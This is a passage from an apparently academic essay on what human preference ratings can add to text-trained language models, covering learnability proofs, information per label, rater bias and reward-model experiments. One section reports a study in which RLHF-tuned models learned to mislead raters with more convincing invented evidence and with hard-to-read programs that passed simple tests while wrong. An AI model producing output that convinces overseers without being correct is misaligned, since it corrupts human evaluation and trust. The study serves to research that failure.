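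Without that assumption, the learner can fail. The proof uses a family of languages, based on Python, that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages can check whether a number n is less than M. Suppose the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the check came out true each time. These results fit both an infinite M and an M of 1,001, for which the check would fail at n = 1,001. Trying more numbers would still leave a larger finite M possible, so no learner succeeds on the whole family.

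A learner that knew M would have no trouble, so it lacks only that one fact from outside the text. Someone would have to state the value of M explicitly, because human ratings don't supply it. A rater who marks "true" as the better answer for n = 500 only gives the learner one more answer of the kind it already had.

Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be at least as hard. Their standard is also very strict, since a learner that guessed M was infinite would fail even if it was wrong only about numbers nobody ever uses.

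### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a much more optimistic result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They studied entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat".

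In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Someone who has just said that John has at least two cats could always say "John has a cat" next, so that sentence is exactly as likely as repeating the first one. "John has three cats" is less likely, because some of these speakers believe he has only two. Anyone who knew the exact probabilities could therefore identify the entailments without knowing what a cat is.

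Real people don't talk like this, so the main theorem assumes *Gricean* speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. They prefer sentences that tell the listener something new, and they avoid long ones. For such speakers, sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

$p(xy)$ is the probability of a text that begins with $x$ followed by $y$, and the dollar sign marks the end of a text. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$, and the right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has just said $y$. If $x$ entails $y$, then saying $y$ after $x$ is as redundant as saying $y$ twice.

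The two theorems don't contradict each other, because the learner has different information in each. In the 2021 theorem, the learner gets finitely many answers about equality and must handle an infinite family of languages. The 2022 theorem assumes a finite set of sentences, a known theory of how speakers choose among them, and exact probabilities, which no finite body of text provides. Merrill and colleagues estimate that approximating the test by counting sentences in a corpus would take about $10^{10}$ sentences for four-word sentences and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. The second figure is ten million times the training data of GPT-3. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but the formula depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make the model's estimates of that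 frequency accurate.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The score separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but on most datasets the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicts, with entailed sentences *more* likely than expected. People repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In six kinds of web text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, while Gricean speakers would produce such sentences at most about 0.001% of the time. The score also became more accurate over the pre-training of Pythia-12b, a base model, so text can teach something about entailment without any ratings. But recovering that information from the model required a more accurate theory of how people write than the theorem assumed.

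Both theorems are about relational grounding, meaning the relations between expressions. If we swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout a corpus, the pattern of entailments would be the same apart from the swap, and a model could learn it just as well. We therefore can't conclude from a model's success on entailment that "cat" refers to cats.

### Meanings that the words leave open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a limit that applies to text and ratings alike. They ask how well a system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. A Mandarin speaker can ask "have chewing gum?" without a pronoun, and a listener at the table knows whether the question is about her or someone else. Write $M$ for the intended meaning, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context. The uncertainty that remains after hearing the words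 splits into two parts:

$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for someone who knows the context, and the second is the ambiguity that the context would resolve. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the total limits how often any system given only the words can identify the meaning. For example, if a sentence leaves two meanings equally likely, no such system can be right more than half the time, however it was trained.

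They tested the bound on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which drop a pronoun. The bound put the best possible accuracy at about 94%. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise predicts "I", got 85%. Classifiers using the internal states of six models did little better than the rule, even though two of the models were instruction-tuned and three also processed images.

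Ratings can't raise this ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the input the model receives when someone uses it. A longer prompt can raise it, since earlier conversation counts as context. Ratings could still teach a model to ask who the user means, which would improve communicative grounding.

### How much a label can carry

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. If raters make mistakes, it carries less than that about which answer is really better. Suppose each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and raters pick it with probability $p$, regardless of which side it is on. The information per label is then

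$$I = 1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A rater who is always right provides one bit per label, and a rater who guesses provides none.

Measuring a rater's accuracy $p$ directly requires knowing the right answers, but we can estimate it from how often raters agree. Two raters who make independent mistakes agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If, for illustration, they agree 73% of the time, then $p^2-p+0.135=0$, and $p$ is about 0.84. At that accuracy $H(p)$ is about 0.64, so each label carries about 0.36 bits. A million labels then carry at most about 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes, enough to settle at most 360,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

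Even this estimate is optimistic. The equation has a second solution, $p=0.16$, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether raters are usually right or usually wrong. Raters who share a misconception also make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement and makes them look more accurate than they are. And a label adds less information if the model can already predict which answer is better. If the starting model gives the better answer a 90% chance of being better, the same label adds only about 0.14 bits.

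Text supplies far more information. OLMo 2 7B, an open model used in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), had processed 3,896 billion tokens by the end of its main pre-training stage. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that a training token contains about 3 bits of usable information. At that rate, OLMo's text would contain about 1.5 terabytes. A model with 7 billion parameters can't store that much, but at 16 bits per parameter it can hold up to 14 gigabytes, which is still about 300,000 times the 45 kilobytes.

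| Source | Amount | Upper limit on information |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B's pre-training text, at 3 bits per token | 3,896 billion tokens | about 1.5 terabytes |
| What 7 billion parameters can store, at 16 bits each | – | about 14 gigabytes |
| Labels from raters who are right 84% of the time | 1 million labels (assumed) | about 45 kilobytes |

Much of the information in text concerns spelling, word order and the writer's choice among equally good words, so text doesn't necessarily contribute 300,000 times as much grounding as preference labels.

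The limit also applies only to the choices, and people contribute to post-training in other ways. By the same estimate of 3 bits per token, a person who writes a 200-token demonstration could convey about 600 bits, as much as 1,650 of these labels. The prompts people write show what they ask about. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that written comments on an answer can also convey far more than a choice.

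A choice also leaves out how much better the preferred answer is. For example, suppose a model double-checks its reasoning. In nine cases out of ten, the check is unnecessary, and raters slightly prefer the shorter answer without it. In the tenth, the check prevents a serious mistake. Nine of the ten labels then count against checking, even though it is well worth doing. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) concludes that comparisons can fail to improve a model for this kind of reason, or make it significantly worse, even when developers collect them during training and at scale. It considers telling raters not to penalize unnecessary backtracking as one remedy, but this requires developers to know in advance which behavior they want.

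Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, for a wide range of assumptions about how people choose, learning from preferences is little or no harder than learning from numerical rewards. This seems to disagree, but in the reward-based models they consider, such as Bradley-Terry, raters choose more consistently when the difference in reward is larger, so the frequency of their choices reveals its size. If raters always pick the shorter answer, however slight its advantage, the frequency of their choices doesn't reveal how large that advantage is.

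### What tuning does with the labels

The best policy under RLHF's penalized objective is the reweighted copy of the reference model that DPO relies on, and its exact formula shows how much a reward can change. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Consider a candidate policy that multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

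$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\tau\log Z$. When we put this into $J$, the terms with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\tau\log Z-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the candidate is the best policy.

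Suppose the reference model gives a true answer with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.8, and the true answer's reward is higher by $2\tau$. The true answer's factor is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the false answer's factor. The weights become $0.2\times 7.4=1.48$ and 0.8, so the true answer's probability rises to $1.48/2.28$, or about 0.65. If the true answer had started at 0.001, the same reward would have raised it only to about 0.007. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the difference in the results is due to what the model had learned before.

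An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because no finite factor can raise it. Language models almost never assign exactly zero to a string, so in practice the obstacle is sampling. To reach even odds, an answer with a starting probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of about $21\tau$. With a weak penalty, such as $\tau=0.1$, this is only 2.1 points, equivalent to 89% of raters preferring it, so under the formula even this answer could become common. But if the candidate answers come from the model, raters would have to read about a billion of them to see it once. A person or another model has to supply the answer before raters can prefer it.

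### Why a few bits can be enough

Ratings can still matter a lot even if they contain only 45 kilobytes of information. A base model can continue a text in the style of an encyclopedia or a flat-earth forum, and one bit is enough to specify which. Selecting one of a thousand kinds of writer takes about 10 bits. If the base model already represents the relevant facts, a small signal could make it state them far more often.

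*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author calls speculative, argues that next-token training provides a huge number of bits but most have little to do with whether the model succeeds at a given task, while every bit of a reward concerns success. That would explain why tuning can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten steps, and why it works only on a strong base model, since learning a language from scratch takes far more bits than rewards provide. The post is about reinforcement learning in general and assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want, which is a big assumption when the reward comes from human raters.

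Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. The reward was 1 when the final answer to a math problem was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Everything the model learned in that run fits in 26 bytes, about 1/1,700 of the ceiling for a million labels. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised accuracy to only 83%.

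Some of that gain may come from learning how to lay out an answer, because another table in the paper lists the same model at 88% on GSM8K before this training. On the harder MATH500 test, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance toward longer answers. Llama models needed much larger updates, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. The rewards were also automatic and the tasks purely mathematical, so the experiment shows how much a few bits can improve a model but doesn't measure the effect of feedback from human raters.

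Larger training runs also fit the argument. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit for each of the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or about 660 kilobytes in total. In the company's experiments on math problems, reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model worked as well when it adjusted only about 3 million added parameters as when it adjusted all 8 billion.

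### Where the ideal formula fails

The formula treats each prompt separately, but real tuning changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. A few labels can therefore improve answers to many questions nobody rated. A preference for confident answers on easy questions can also spread to questions where confidence isn't justified. An answer that was almost impossible before tuning may even become common without anyone rating it, if tuning trains the model to reason in steps and those steps lead to that answer.

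Real training also stops long before it reaches the optimum, and its effects before then can differ from what the formula predicts. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards can raise accuracy, although in theory they should leave the model unchanged. They used a version of OLMo 2 from just after its main pre-training stage, when it had begun training on more selective data. It solved 13.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. In 16 runs with random rewards, its accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and the best run ended at 57%. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, but choosing one of 16 runs provides at most 4 bits of information, and the average doesn't depend on that choice.

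A slightly earlier version of the model, trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, gained only 2.9 points on average, so the difference between the two must come from what each had learned before. Mao and colleagues think that a prompt can elicit useful behavior the model doesn't yet produce reliably, and that some of the random updates happen to strengthen it. They also tried replacing the math questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but without it accuracy never went above 23%. A rise in accuracy after tuning therefore doesn't prove that the labels carried any information about which answers were right.

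## What raters agree and disagree about

Tuning can raise accuracy even when the labels are random, so it is easier to look for raters' knowledge in the ratings themselves. A rating conveys information about the world only if it depends on how the world is. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that gives the correct dose of a medicine. If she would have preferred it for its tidy layout even with a dangerous dose, her choice shows only that she likes tidy layouts.

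### Five parts of a rating

Let $y_{ir}$ be how strongly rater $r$ leans toward the first answer in pair $i$. A simple model splits this into five parts:

$$y_{ir}=\underbrace{\beta F_i}_{\text{fact}}+\underbrace{\gamma S_i}_{\text{style}}+\underbrace{V_{i,g(r)}}_{\text{group values}}+\underbrace{T_{ir}}_{\text{taste}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_{ir}}_{\text{noise}}$$

$F_i$ is how much more accurate the first answer is than the second, and $S_i$ is how much longer, more confident or better formatted it is. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly raters in general respond to accuracy and style. $V$ is the preference that members of the rater's group $g(r)$ share because of their values. $T$ is the rater's own lasting taste, including any unusual liking for long or short answers. The noise $\varepsilon$ changes if she judges the same pair again.

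If the parts vary independently, their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(F)+\gamma^2\operatorname{Var}(S)+\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

Only the first term can carry knowledge of the world. It can be small because raters don't notice accuracy (a small $\beta$) or because the answers hardly differ in accuracy (a small $\operatorname{Var}(F)$).

Researchers have to show raters the same pair of answers twice to separate noise from taste. Separating taste from group values requires several raters from each group and a record of who belongs to which. Fact and style are harder to separate because both belong to the answer and affect all raters. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses the standard split of rating variance into the things rated, the raters, the interaction between the two, and error. This split would put both fact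 and style under the things rated.

### Agreement without knowledge

The correlation between two raters from the same group, across many pairs, is

$$\rho=\frac{\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(F)+\gamma^2\operatorname{Var}(S)+\sigma_V^2}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Suppose fact accounts for 10% of the variance in ratings, style for 40%, group values for 10%, individual taste for 20% and noise for 20%. The correlation between two raters from the same group is then 0.6, and swapping the shares of fact and style leaves it unchanged. Averaging five raters from the group cuts the variance from taste and noise to a fifth and raises the reliability of the rating to 0.88, but style still accounts for four times as much of the variance as fact.

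Percentages of agreement also don't show whether raters know the right answer. Suppose each pair has one true and one false answer, and the more confident answer is the true one half the time. One pool of raters knows the subject and picks the true answer 90% of the time. Another knows nothing about it and picks the more confident answer 90% of the time. In both pools, two raters agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%, of the pairs, but the raters in the second pool are right only half the time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) cites 80% agreement across more than 5,000 human judgments in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, which is close to what either pool would produce.

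Agreement is often lower. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on chatbots that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons again and, excluding ties, agreed with the original users 68% of the time.

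Language models can agree with human raters, and with each other, more than the raters agree among themselves. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 chatbot responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the workers' average score (0.583) than an individual worker did with the average of the others (0.320). This doesn't show that o3 knew more, because one person's score contains a lot of taste and noise. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared how people and nine language models judged hateful comments. On seven of eight questions, such as how insulting a comment was, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Models trained on similar text can agree this way without checking anything.

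### Confidence and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found direct evidence that raters share a preference for confident prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, they had models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

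| Tone of the answers | Marked factually wrong by crowd workers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' order is the reverse of the researchers'. They marked confident answers as wrong least often, although the researchers found the most errors there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so their percentages are rough, and they weren't neutral judges because they suspected that confidence misleads people. But the elevenfold difference for confident answers is too large for either problem to explain easily.

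The instructions asked the crowd workers to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers received 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which corresponds to less than three minutes at the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour. Hosking and colleagues also combined several workers' marks by majority, so an error that only one worker noticed would not be counted.

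Another test shows that the workers' overall impression of an answer affected their judgment of its facts. The researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. This doesn't make its facts less true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but workers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' scores for correctness matched their scores for overall quality almost perfectly. Correctness may influence the overall score, but the test with mismatched prompts suggests that the overall impression also influences the correctness score.

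When a separate group of workers scored overall quality, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. This may not all be bias, since better answers may justifiably sound more assertive.

### Changing what raters can check

Researchers could separate the effects of fact and style on judges' choices by changing what the judges know while keeping the answers the same. They would give each pair of answers to three kinds of judge: raters who can check evidence, raters who see only the answers, and a language model that sees only the answers. If raters with evidence pick the true answer more often than raters without it, the answers' length, tone or layout can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same answers.

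Evidence may still change how much attention raters pay to style. The design should therefore include equal numbers of pairs where the true answer is the more confident one and where it is the more cautious one. Write $t$ for the effect of truth and $c$ for the effect of confidence. The log odds of picking the true answer are then $t+c$ when the true answer is the more confident one, and $t-c$ when it is the more cautious one. Adding the two and halving gives $t$, and subtracting and halving gives $c$. All the numbers in this example are invented:

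| Judge | Picks the true answer when it is more confident | Picks the true answer when it is more cautious | Effect of truth, $t$ | Effect of confidence, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who can check evidence | 90% | 80% | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Raters who see only the answers | 80% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Model that sees only the answers | 75% | 35% | 0.24 | 0.86 |

For raters without evidence, for example, 80% corresponds to log odds of 1.39 and 40% to −0.41. Half their sum, 0.49, is the effect of truth, and half their difference, 0.90, is the effect of confidence, so confidence sways these raters more. The effect of truth on the model without any rater is 0.24. What people know from memory and experience adds 0.25, and checking evidence adds another 1.30. In this invented case, a model would learn little about the facts beyond what text had taught it from raters who don't check, but could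 learn much more from raters who do.

A chat model's judgments may reflect what earlier raters knew. An old base model may judge badly simply because it is weak, which would make the raters look more knowledgeable than they are.

The design also needs a fourth group, a model that receives the same evidence as the raters. If that evidence is a set of Wikipedia pages and the model does as well as the raters, the raters have only passed on more text. To test whether raters contribute something that text doesn't, the study should include evidence they can observe themselves, such as the taste of a dish they cooked from a recipe.

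### Comparisons close to this design

The closest existing experiment is in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which asked crowd workers whether claims were true or false. Each condition had 16 workers, who each judged 20 claims. Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, and those who also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time. Without the paragraphs, ChatGPT did about as well as the workers, at 59.5%, and with them it was right 78% of the time.

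People may still know more than a model in some cases. The claims came from a game in which players write them to fool each other, so they were unusually hard for people. ChatGPT had also been through preference tuning, so it wasn't a model of text alone. The evidence was text too, so the improvement in the workers' accuracy doesn't show what they knew from experience.

Another group of workers saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, so they were in a similar position to a rater reading a chatbot's answer. They were right 74% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when the explanation was wrong. On those same claims, workers with the paragraphs were right 54% of the time, and workers with neither were right 49% of the time. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the paragraphs. Some workers said they knew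 nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT.

A study of scientific answers compares people who can check with models that can't. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices by researchers who could open the cited papers, and had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the papers. Their regression has the form

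$$\operatorname{logit}P(y=1\mid u)=X\beta+Zu$$

Here $X$ contains measured differences between the answers, such as length and number of citations, and $u$ contains effects that vary with the subject, the type of question and the models that wrote the answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points when researchers were the raters and by 5.2 to 7.5 points when models were. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points among the researchers. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' choices, but two of the rater models strongly preferred longer answers.

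Visible features seem to raise researchers' ratings less than they raise these models' ratings, but we can't tell whether that is because the researchers opened the papers or because they are trained scientists. Having a group of researchers rate the answers without access to the papers would settle this. The regression also leaves out whether the answers were accurate. It could estimate the five parts of a rating if we added checked accuracy to $X$ and the individual rater and her group to $u$.

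On the site SciArena, researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, found that these voters preferred citations that supported the claims attached to them. General users were less discerning in Search Arena, where one more unit of supporting citations multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33, and one more unit of irrelevant citations by 1.31. Length multiplied the odds by 1.40 there and by 1.15 in SciArena. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) likewise found no significant preference among users for news sources with better quality ratings. The two sites differ in their questions and answers as well as their voters, and SciArena removes formatting such as bold text, so expertise may explain only part of the contrast.

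Few studies seem to directly compare how experts and crowd workers judge the accuracy of chatbot answers. The MultiPref data would allow such a comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes how two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd workers judged each pair of answers, and all four also said which answer was more truthful. Any such comparison has to verify who the experts are. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, other crowd workers 69%, and students recruited locally for their expertise 80.8%.

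Crowds can judge facts to some extent, though. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowd workers scored the truthfulness of public statements, and their combined scores were higher for statements that expert fact-checkers had rated as more truthful. Those workers were judging truth directly, whereas raters in preference tuning usually judge which answer is better, and truth is only one of several considerations.

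### Misled with the evidence at hand

Raters can also have the evidence in front of them and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured raters' errors before and after tuning a small model. The model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, selected one of two answers to a question about it and generated an argument for that answer. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming version, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

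The researchers tuned the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on judgments from people who evaluated arguments like these without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after tuning | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
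|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Tuning hardly improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved of their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. When the models had been tuned on judgments of similar arguments, raters were wrong on more than half the questions, which is worse than chance. If developers had used these judgments for another round of tuning, the labels would on average have favored the wrong answer.

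The raters hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after tuning, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. But the tuned model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were also harder to read, so the programmers had to rely on tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

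In terms of the five-part model, tuning made the visible qualities of the answers a worse guide to the facts. Rejecting self-contradictory arguments works well for a rater while wrong answers tend to contradict themselves, but once the model stops contradicting itself, a rater using the same rule will accept wrong answers. A split into fact and style measured on the starting model's answers may therefore not hold for the tuned model's.

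The programming task gives another measure of how much the students relied on simple checks. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). The correlation with another student's verdict was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

The models had only 7 billion parameters, and raters given hours to work would presumably have caught more errors. No group worked without the passage, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence helped. Wen and colleagues also tuned a model on correctness itself. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the trouble came from rewarding what convinces people, not from the tuning procedure.

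### Disagreement that is not error

Many researchers object to treating disagreement between raters as a failure to recognize the better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Some raters clearly preferred one answer while others clearly preferred the other in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, and a pair could have several causes.

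| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer was a first-person description of a robust, scalable server, and the other was a command prompt awaiting input. Both are reasonable readings, and knowledge of databases doesn't make either one correct. In discussing the 68% agreement between experts and users, Miroyan and colleagues similarly point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what she wanted.

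Errors explain few of these disagreements, but facts may still matter a lot in ratings. The sample includes only pairs that raters disagreed about, so it leaves out errors so obvious that every rater rejected the answer, and errors that nobody noticed. The table therefore shows what divides raters but can't be used to measure how much a typical rating depends on fact.

Some apparent noise comes from the form of the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates mistakes from forced choices, where a rater finds more than one option acceptable but has to pick one. If she picks a different one next time, she hasn't contradicted herself. Letting raters mark every acceptable answer would remove this noise.

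Measuring differences between groups requires data about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to the rater's profile and includes samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains safety ratings of each conversation from many people, along with their age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers can use such data to estimate how much group values contribute to ratings. Both datasets concentrate on sensitive material, where that contribution is probably larger than it would be for questions about geography.

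Groups can also disagree because they know different things, rather than because they hold different values. People in Lagos may reject a wrong answer about Lagos bus fares because they know the fares, while people in London accept it because it sounds plausible. The evidence-access design can distinguish these causes, because letting everyone look up the fares should reduce disagreement that comes from knowledge but not disagreement that comes from values.

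Ordinary preference tuning ignores these distinctions. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or knowledge. They prove that, with unlimited data, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking doesn't account for how much better or worse an answer is for each person.

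Counting preferences without measuring their strength is a problem when only a few raters know the facts. In a hypothetical case, 100 raters compare two answers about picking edible mushrooms. Eighty slightly prefer the more fluent answer, valuing it 1 point above the other. The remaining 20 recognize that it describes a poisonous species and value it 100 points below the other. The average difference is $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 100=-19.2$, strongly against the fluent answer. But the fluent answer wins 80% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher reward, and collecting more ratings from the same population doesn't fix this.

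Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They also measure how much of the variation in scores is due to differences between answers, and a low share suggests hidden context. In their experiment, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected this conflict, and when prompts were manipulative, a reward model that penalized answers with a wide range of scores was much less likely to prefer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models of this kind on every rater's label and found them better than ordinary ones at identifying which pairs would divide raters.

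Such a model could flag the mushroom answer as controversial, but its output wouldn't show why raters disagreed. If the 20 raters had disliked the answer's tone, the choices would still have split 80 to 20, and the predicted range could be the same. Developers could find out by giving the other 80 raters a field guide and asking them again. If most changed their minds, the 20 had known something about mushrooms that the others hadn't.

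## Experiments on reward models

When a few raters know that a mushroom is poisonous, RLHF can pass this on to the language model only if the reward model learns it from their choices. Researchers can check whether the reward model has learned it by giving it a question and an answer and reading the score, without training a chatbot.

Reward models start as language models because, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, judging an answer requires an understanding of language. Their only new input is then the comparisons. But researchers can't compare a reward model's scores from before and after this training, because the layer that outputs the score is new and its scores mean nothing until it has trained on some comparisons. To find out what text contributed, they have to vary the starting model or get judgments out of it in some other way.

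### The same comparisons on different starting models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models trained on the same comparisons score answers differently when they start from different language models, using Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Some of the same researchers had earlier had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

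The new study tested ten highly ranked reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 54 versions of the question, half of them asking for the worst thing, and lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency* ("success", "skills") or *communion* ("friends", "relationships"). When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

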